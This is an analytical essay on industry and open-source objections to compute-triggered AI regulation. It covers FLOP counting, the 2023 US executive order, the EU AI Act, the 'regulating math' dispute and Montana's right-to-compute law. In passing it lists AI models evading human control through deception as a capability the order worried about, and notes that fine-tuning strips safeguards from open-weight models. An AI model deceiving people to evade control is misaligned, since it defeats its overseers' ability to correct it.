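# Innovation and open-source objections to compute-triggered AI regulation

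## How a compute trigger works and what its critics object to

A compute trigger is a rule that imposes legal duties on an AI model, or on the company behind it, once the computation used to train the model passes a set threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first one, set at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25, and American legislators have since written several more into state and federal bills. The objections from technology companies, open-source advocates and some academics range from the choice of number to the idea of imposing duties on a model before anyone has done harm with it.

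Compute triggers are based on training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. FLOP is a count of operations, while chip makers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the count to the distance a car has travelled.

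### Counting the operations

Training feeds a language model a very long text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it consists of, so that its predictions of the text improve. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward, when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four on the way back, when the computer works out how to adjust each parameter. Hence the standard estimate:

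C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Other models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For these *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active on each token, so such a model can be very large and still have a modest count.

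Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example, because the company published both numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta could have trained the same model on 4 trillion tokens and stayed under the EU threshold, but would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the American one. Small models stay far below both thresholds even when trained on a great deal of text. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama, and *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24.

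A company can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. A provider that rents out the chips can check such a figure without seeing the model.

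Deciding which computation to count is the harder problem. For its 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain capabilities from a large parent without the parent's training counting towards its total. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, which for Llama 3.1 405B gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

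Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Two models with the same count may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, whether or not the count includes fine-tuning.

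### The rules and what they trigger

The table sets out the main rules in dispute. A developer-size test is a further condition based on the company's revenue or spending.

| Rule | Threshold | Developer-size test | Duty triggered | Status, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
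| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, leading to notification and safety work | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | None on the company; training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability, backed by civil suits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Company revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
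| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (2026) | "Frontier" models, with duties rising by developer size | Top tier: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Published framework and audits; outside assessment for the top tier | In a House committee |

The European entry is the only one in the table that binds the largest developers across a whole continent today. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by the European Parliament's research service, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The EU amended the Act that summer and postponed many other deadlines, but the duties for the largest models stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. In Washington, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).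 A co-sponsor's office said the bill would also preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal law would displace them.

These rules use the compute threshold in four ways, and one statute may combine several. The lightest is a reporting requirement, under which a company does not need a licence to continue. Under the executive order, a company above the threshold of 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

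A trigger can also require safety work. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents. This takes much more staff and time than filing a notice.

The AI Act applies those duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, and the Commission accepts or rejects its arguments. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that crossing this threshold is sufficient but not necessary for classification, since the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds. Under the executive order's interim definition, crossing 10^26 FLOP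 was both sufficient and necessary for a general-purpose model to be covered.

Lastly, a trigger can expose a developer to two kinds of liability. One is a penalty for neglecting a duty, such as the AI Act's fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other is responsibility for damage that somebody else does with the model, which worries developers of open models most because of how they release their work.

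### Open weights

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public. Open source, in the stricter sense carried over from software, also requires a licence that lets anyone use and change the system for any purpose, along with the code and enough information about the data for others to study how the developer built it. Politicians and companies often use the two terms interchangeably. Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta released under its own licence, is open-weight in the sense used here.

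With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can keep records, close abusive accounts, fix faults overnight or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can run them on a private machine with no connection to the developer, copy them and pass them on. The developer cannot see the requests or disable the copies. It can take down its own download page and sue people who break the licence if it can identify them, but neither step deletes existing copies.

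Users can also remove safeguards shipped with the weights. Meta published Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens Llama's inputs and outputs, but users can run Llama without it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning removes the enforcement mechanisms inside a model, though controls on an outside platform can persist. The European Commission lists recalling a model from the market among its powers, but for an open-weight model such an order could do little more than stop further official distribution.

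### The objections and the common reply

Six complaints recur from one rule to the next.

- Critics call the number arbitrary, because no experiment shows that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations and is safe just below. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation over time, so a fixed line drifts away from whatever it once marked.
- A trigger treats scale as a proxy for guilt, opponents argue, since it singles out a developer for the size of a training run before the model has hurt anyone. Culpability, or blameworthiness for a harm, should in their view depend on what the developer did or failed to do.
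- Open release suffers, on this account, because a developer who may have to answer for what strangers do with a model has good reason to keep its weights private. Lawyers call this a chilling effect: people drop, delay or restrict a lawful activity for fear of legal consequences.
- Universities and non-profit laboratories fear the burden on research, since they lack the compliance staff of a large company. Even those that never train a large model themselves often work on derivative models, which they make by modifying or further training somebody else's.
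- Training consists of additions and multiplications, and opponents object that a law which counts them regulates mathematics instead of harm. They prefer use-based regulation, meaning rules that attach to what an AI system is used for or to the person who misuses it.
- Compliance takes money and time that rivals in other countries may not have to spend, so the regulated country could lose its lead. Newcomers at home would suffer more than established companies, which can spread the cost over larger revenues.

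Defenders of compute triggers mostly answer all six objections by saying that compute is a first filter that is easy to apply. Heim and Koessler make this case at greatest length. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and knows it before release, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release. Developers can't easily reduce compute to avoid the trigger, because with the same methods a smaller training run produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. Closer examination can then identify which of the models above the threshold are dangerous. They compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services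 Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their risks.

Heim and Koessler concede to the critics that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts how well a model fits its training text, that fit predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is loose. They cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned the link between compute and risk and warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Compute has probably become an even cruder proxy since then. Ansari describes how developers now improve a model's abilities after training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and concludes that thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but cannot be a whole regulatory regime. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny, with a mechanism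 for updating it.

### How the duty changes the force of an objection

If the compute threshold is only a filter, the harm from wrongly catching a model depends on the duties it then faces. The objection that the threshold is arbitrary seems weak when the duty is to file a report, because a harmless model above the line only creates some paperwork for its developer. When the duty is expensive safety work, the same error may take up months of the developer's time. A presumption falls in between, since the provider can contest it but has to pay for the evidence. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error, but it is a reason to add other tests rather than to have none. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be.

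The complaint about guilt has little force against a reporting duty, which does not imply wrongdoing. Nor does it quite fit a statute that uses compute to decide which companies must take precautions but treats whether they took them as a separate question. It is strongest where the size of the training run itself counts towards fault. Defenders of compute thresholds differ on this use. Heim and Koessler write that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and criminal law should "of course" not hinge on compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, suggest that a court could treat high compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm. The two positions are compatible, since evidence of foreseeability is weaker than a threshold for liability, but such evidence might still worry a developer facing a lawsuit.

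Requirements to notify a government before training, or to test a model before publication, burden open-weight developers about as much as other developers. After release, however, open-weight developers cannot comply with a duty to monitor users or shut down every copy, and they can no longer reduce their risk of liability for later misuse. Supporters of regulation argue that because released weights cannot be recalled, the last chance to find a dangerous capability is before publication, and a rule that applies only after misuse comes too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

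The objection about mathematics involves the same disagreement. It is the only one of the six that applies about equally to all four uses, because even a requirement to report a training run is a duty attached to training. Heim and Koessler partly agree with the critics. They hold that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that bias in hiring, for instance, calls for rules on hiring systems. The remaining dispute is whether the law should require anything of a developer before somebody uses the model.

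The burden on research and competition depends more on the cost of compliance and where the threshold is set. Few university groups could spend $70 million on a single run. But Heim and Koessler also report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller organisations over time unless a size test excludes them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a 2026 opinion newsletter, grants that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on very large companies. It still objects that if too few outside assessors qualify, a growing company could wait for months, and the shortage would have the same effect as a ban.

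## The 2023 US executive order and the charge of regulating mathematics

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its compute trigger imposed only a reporting requirement, yet it drew the most sweeping of the six objections, that the government had begun to regulate mathematics. The charge came first from investors and engineers and later played a part in a presidential campaign. Montana has since written a protected right to compute into law.

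### Reports above 10^26 operations

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. The order required companies' reports on a "dual-use foundation model" to cover security, red-teaming and who held the model's weights. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Running at full rated speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

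The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by ability. The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards. There was no agreed test for these abilities in 2023, so the order used 10^26 operations as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

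Critics sometimes mistook the parameter count for the trigger, which made the order look much broader than it was. Meta's Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of that year, had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of its training compute is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one per cent of the order's threshold.

The order set no separate threshold for open-weight models. It applied the same definition to "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", such as those whose weights are posted publicly on the internet. It stated that such releases could bring substantial benefits to innovation as well as security risks, including the removal of safeguards. Its provisions on these models imposed a duty only on the Commerce Department, which had 270 days to consult the public and advise the president.

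### The letter to Biden and Sinofsky's essay

By 3 November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had sent Biden an open letter. The engineer Colin McNamara summarised it that day in his post *Open Source AI* (2023) as a warning against restrictions on open-source AI. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer that publishes model weights. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, predicted that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

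The letter damaged its credibility by claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later acknowledged that this was untrue. The unsolved problem weakens the argument about mathematics, because it is harder to claim that the equations are all there is to examine when developers cannot predict a model's abilities from them.

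Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, made a fuller case in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* the week the order was signed. He asked readers to imagine a 1970s government that feared fast calculation and limited microprocessor speeds, or one that feared large databases and let only IBM build them. He argued that engineers know hard-coded limits soon go out of date and programmers find ways around them. He compared the 10^26 threshold to early encryption rules that restricted the number of bits in a key.

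Sinofsky admitted that he had no idea where the threshold of 10^26 operations came from. He guessed that large companies had proposed it while advising the government, because it would not interfere with their own plans. He offered no evidence, and large companies would have been the first to file reports because they were closest to the threshold. His fear for newcomers makes more sense as a prediction about later rules, or about a fixed threshold that smaller companies could reach as chips get cheaper. He also complained that an executive order lets a president act without the debate that a statute requires, and that the next president can undo it.

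Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, likewise called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Casado told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and that their warnings could lead to rules that stifle useful work.

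These critics still wanted the law to apply to AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) distinguished regulating a technology from regulating its applications. a16z's later *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* called for rules on harmful use and none on model development. Sinofsky thought existing law covered the uses of AI, since a doctor who makes a bad diagnosis with a computer's help remains liable.

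### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

Marc Andreessen made the phrase about mathematics famous. In July 2024 he and Horowitz recorded a podcast to explain why they were endorsing Donald Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that the two men had told the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its applications, might ultimately mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. In what Andreessen called a "verbatim" reply, a White House official supposedly told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same again, saying "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to lead in a bad direction. Andreessen said he could not tolerate linear algebra becoming a state secret.

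Andreessen returned to the subject that December in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. By then he was calling the meetings "absolutely horrifying". TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates them to May 2024. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the founders had named two of the officials they met, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Fortune's report does not identify the official who made the remark about mathematics.

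Sullivan responded in January 2025, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. He recalled Andreessen urging him to think about the advantage of having the world's AI applications run on American technology, which Sullivan considered a fair point. He did not address the remark about classification, and he may have been describing another conversation. Asked generally about Andreessen's criticism in Klein and Buchanan's *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, replied that the administration had tried to build institutions for its successors and that officials should understand a problem before acting on it. TechCrunch reported the response of OpenAI's head under the headline *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*.

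David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, backed Andreessen by replying "True" when a clip of the interview circulated again in 2026, according to *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) from MRC Free Speech America, a partisan outlet. Sacks is a political ally, and his reply adds no new evidence about what happened. The account therefore rests on the two founders, who have told it consistently but were campaigning against the administration when they told it. None of the replies from Sullivan, Buchanan or Altman settles whether an official said those words.

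The founders were also the first to bring up mathematics. According to the firm's notes to a podcast, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues' *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz told a Biden official that regulating AI means regulating math. If the official then brought up nuclear physics, it was to answer that argument.

Whatever the official said, Executive Order 14110 gave nobody the power to classify algorithms. The ordinary classification system, which President Obama set out in a 2009 order, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. To make a private company's algorithms secret, the government would have had to find another law or persuade Congress to pass one. The alleged threat is a reason to worry about what officials might have wanted next, but it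 is little evidence of what a reporting duty would do.

### Calculation as conduct

The charge of regulating mathematics combines four claims: that calculation harms nobody, that code and weights are protected speech, that nobody can contain mathematics, and that a count of operations has no moral or legal meaning. A person can accept one and reject the rest.

The order covered a company's decision to commit tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to a single project, which also takes buildings, electricity, contracts and staff. Multiplication itself harms no one, and the order did not restrict it. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law similarly treats running a factory as conduct, even though the factory's chemistry is only atoms rearranging themselves.

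The law also covers activities that consist almost entirely of calculation. A bank transfer changes numbers in databases, and computer fraud can be committed just by sending the right data. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use to price assets and estimate losses. The regulators told banks to test and document these models and have people independent of the developers challenge them. This guidance is not generally seen as regulation of statistics itself.

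Ng and Sinofsky have a good answer to these examples. Banking rules apply to a specific activity whose failures regulators had seen many times, while the order imposed duties on a general technology before it had a particular use. Sinofsky stressed that AI products had been on sale for less than a year, so regulators had no record of problems to draw on. The comparison with banking shows that the government can regulate a process made of calculation. Whether it should start regulating AI at the training stage depends on how much danger a general-purpose model carries into every later use, and describing the model as mathematics does not settle that question.

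### Code and weights as speech

Sinofsky suspected that officials were trying to get around the First Amendment, as he thought they had with encryption. He argued that the government could not ban research or published code because these were speech, so it targeted the finished software product instead. He recalled that protesters had printed T-shirts with encryption code, which the export rules treated as a munition.

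The best-known case from that dispute began with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. The judges found that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, or censorship before publication. They stressed that they were not declaring all software expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules and the rehearing never took place.

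*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But the court added that code is also functional, and that judges must consider this when the government regulates it. It therefore called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

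A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning but ruled against the publisher. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law behind the order was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. So "code is speech" is roughly right under American law, but the government may still sometimes restrict code.

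None of these cases concerned model weights, which fit the reasoning less well than source code does. A programmer can read source code and learn the author's method. A large model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would code, although researchers study them with special tools and exchange them as part of their work. Courts could protect the publication of weights because of this scientific use and still apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about dangerous abilities. A ban on releasing weights would face a serious court challenge with an uncertain result. Executive Order 14110 contained no such ban, so this part of the objection applied to a rule that the order's critics feared.

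The order did require disclosure, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A confidential statement of how many operations a company used is very different from those reports, but a published opinion of how dangerous its own product might be is more similar. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed by Trump, has since given the argument official backing by calling for a list of state AI laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

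### Containing mathematics

The nuclear comparison and Andreessen's worry that a government might try to make a branch of mathematics secret both have a basis in history. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about the design of atomic weapons regardless of who had produced it. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests.

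Such attempts also seem to have worked badly in the past. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, helped by espionage. In the 1990s supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books, took them abroad and scanned the pages back into computers. Published model weights can also be carried or sent across borders.

A training run of 10^26 operations is much easier to observe than the spread of algorithms or released weights. It needs a great many specialised chips, which few companies make, in buildings that use as much power as a town. Defenders of compute triggers chose to count operations partly because regulators can then find out who is training the largest models without restricting the circulation of algorithms. The claim that nobody can contain mathematics is correct about knowledge and released weights, but it does not show that a reporting rule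 for large training runs must fail.

Sinofsky's point that programmers work around hard limits is a stronger objection. Developers with better methods can stay below a threshold without hiding anything, so a rule that is easy to enforce may still miss dangerous models.

### The meaning of a number

The claim that an operation count has no moral meaning is correct, and the same is true of most numbers in law. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but a report doesn't mean the customer did anything wrong. The threshold separates transactions worth recording from the rest, and a company can tell in advance whether its own will be reported.

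For years before the order, the US government had restricted exports of computers that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. By 1999 an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the restrictions for some countries, and the government had to raise the limit. The episode supports both sides, since it shows that such counts can have legal force but also that a limit chosen to identify supercomputers can cover office computers within a few years. Inflation has had a similar effect on the cash threshold, because $10,000 is worth much less now than when regulators chose it in the 1970s.

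None of this proves that 10^26 was a good threshold. The order used compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities but gave no evidence that they begin near that point. When Biden signed it, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, so nobody could have checked. The lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences reflected a judgement that some subjects are riskier than others, but the order did not explain why it should be a thousand times lower.

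The reports might have supplied part of the missing evidence, because companies had to share red-teaming results for models above the compute threshold. Over time, officials could have learned whether those models were as dangerous as the order assumed. They would have learned much less about models below the threshold, because the trigger did not require reports from their developers. To find out how many dangerous models fell below the threshold, the government would also have had to test a sample of smaller models.

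### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, and any computing cluster above the size limit. The bureau would then have sent questions about security, testing and ownership of the model weights, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The draft kept the order's threshold for training runs but narrowed the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

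The bureau expected the thresholds to cover at most 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau's estimate may be low, and a company might well spend more on lawyers. Even at several times that amount, the cost would be small compared with a training run in the tens of millions of dollars, so Casado's prediction about expense looks weak for the companies this draft would have covered. The prediction would be more plausible if the threshold stayed fixed while chips became cheaper, or if later officials added safety requirements to the reports.

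The bureau took comments until 11 October and asked specifically about the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and the storage of sensitive information. Commenters could criticize the level of the thresholds, but they had no obvious place to object that the government should not count operations at all, because the president's order had already settled that question. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed.

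### Revocation

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous. They said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and they promised AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as one of 78 Biden actions on a single list. The list's preamble condemned the previous administration's practices in general terms and gave no reason specific to AI. In a second order three days later, Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. He told officials to review all actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The proposed reporting rule was not finalized.

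These reasons overlap with the critics' case on innovation and American leadership but do not include the argument about mathematics. Neither of Trump's orders argued that an operation count is meaningless, that weights are protected speech or that training is only calculation. The concern with ideological bias was about what AI systems tell their users, a subject that played little part in Sinofsky's essay.

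Andreessen and Horowitz may still have influenced the outcome, since they endorsed Trump and named the order among their reasons. But they made three complaints in July 2024, about AI, cryptocurrency policy and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and Andreessen called the tax the "final straw". The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the objection helped to move influential people towards a candidate who already opposed the order.

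Revocation also did not end federal interest in the most capable models. A 2026 order signed by Trump calls for classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach addresses the objection to using compute as a proxy, but still lets the government single out a model for what it could do.

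### Right-to-compute laws

Montana turned the objection into a limit on government with Senate Bill 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, the James Madison Institute, which supports the idea, calls it the first law of its kind in the world.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. It defines "computational resources" broadly, to include hardware, algorithms, cryptography, machine learning and even analogue tools. A state or local restriction on owning or using them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny, and the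 government often fails it. It is much harder to pass than the intermediate scrutiny that the Sixth Circuit prescribed for encryption code in *Junger*.

The Act lists some interests that count as compelling, but the list is not exhaustive. The state may act against conduct that deceives or defrauds the public, against people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and against nuisances from data centres, such as noise. It may also require a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, a duty the Act itself imposes on those who deploy them. An earlier draft would have accepted only interests "in public health or safety". The final version omits those words, so the state can argue for a wider range of purposes. Legislators also replaced a proposed requirement for shutdown capabilities with the lighter requirement of a written policy.

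Most of the listed interests concern harmful uses and physical side effects, which is close to what Ng and a16z had asked for. It is less clear how the Act would treat a compute trigger. The Act applies to government actions that restrict "the common or intended use" of computing resources. A reporting requirement may not do that, because a company that files a report can go on using its chips as before. A rule that delayed training until the company had passed a safety test would be much easier to challenge.

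The central section is also ambiguous. As codified in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), it covers restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this clause as a condition, so that a challenger must first prove that a restriction infringes one of those rights, or as a finding that every such restriction infringes them. The section on legislative intent favours the second reading, because it requires strict justification for "any restrictions" and contains no such clause.

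The Act would not have affected Biden's order, since it covers only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law. It is also an ordinary statute, so it cannot stop a later Montana legislature from passing an exception unless the courts agree that the constitution already contained the right. Supporters in New Hampshire tried to avoid that weakness by proposing an amendment to the state constitution. Members of the Ohio House introduced a right-to-compute bill in 2025, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a version.

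## The EU AI Act and its presumption that large models carry systemic risk

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants, and placed no special duties on large models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made those models famous, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that other companies adapt for their own products. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments.

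Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, proposed three tiers of rules in October. Every foundation model would face transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones, identified by computing power, would face additional requirements. Further rules would cover systems with very large numbers of users. The compute tier became Article 51 of the Act, which contains the presumption of systemic risk.

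### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

On 24 October, the German language model developer Aleph Alpha and the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, issued a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They accepted tiers in principle but rejected a definition based on computing power, arguing that the number of operations neither affected a model's potential risk nor correlated with its capabilities. They added that a fixed threshold would need constant updating and that developers could easily get around it.

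The claim about correlation goes too far, since compute does loosely predict capability. The signatories' other two complaints have held up better, as later work on loopholes shows. Their proposed alternative has received less attention than their objection. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have faced no further duties, while closed developers would have needed outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. A developer's duties would therefore have depended on whether its model was open, regardless of how capable it was.

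Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected to regulating models at all. In October he called them "middleware", a tool for programmers, and said that the developers who build applications should make them safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). A month later he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a passage reposted by the programmer Willison (2023). He argued that governments ban malware without regulating the C programming language, which people can use to write it.

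Mensch's comparison is right about who chooses how the tool is used. It is less convincing about what the tool contributes, because a capable model may teach someone how to attack a network, which a C compiler does not do. Application developers are also badly placed to find dangerous abilities in a model that another company trained. How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how much a model can add to a malicious user's skills, and in 2023 Mensch could reasonably say that nobody had shown it to be very much.

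### The three governments' paper

In mid-November France, Germany and Italy made much of the same case in an informal paper for the other governments, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in applications. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and they opposed a two-tier approach.

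The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. The governments suggested including the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but it could design penalties if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period.

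Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) explained that in practice, for example, the binding rules would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT, an application, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said Parliament could not accept this. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament already wanted in the Act.

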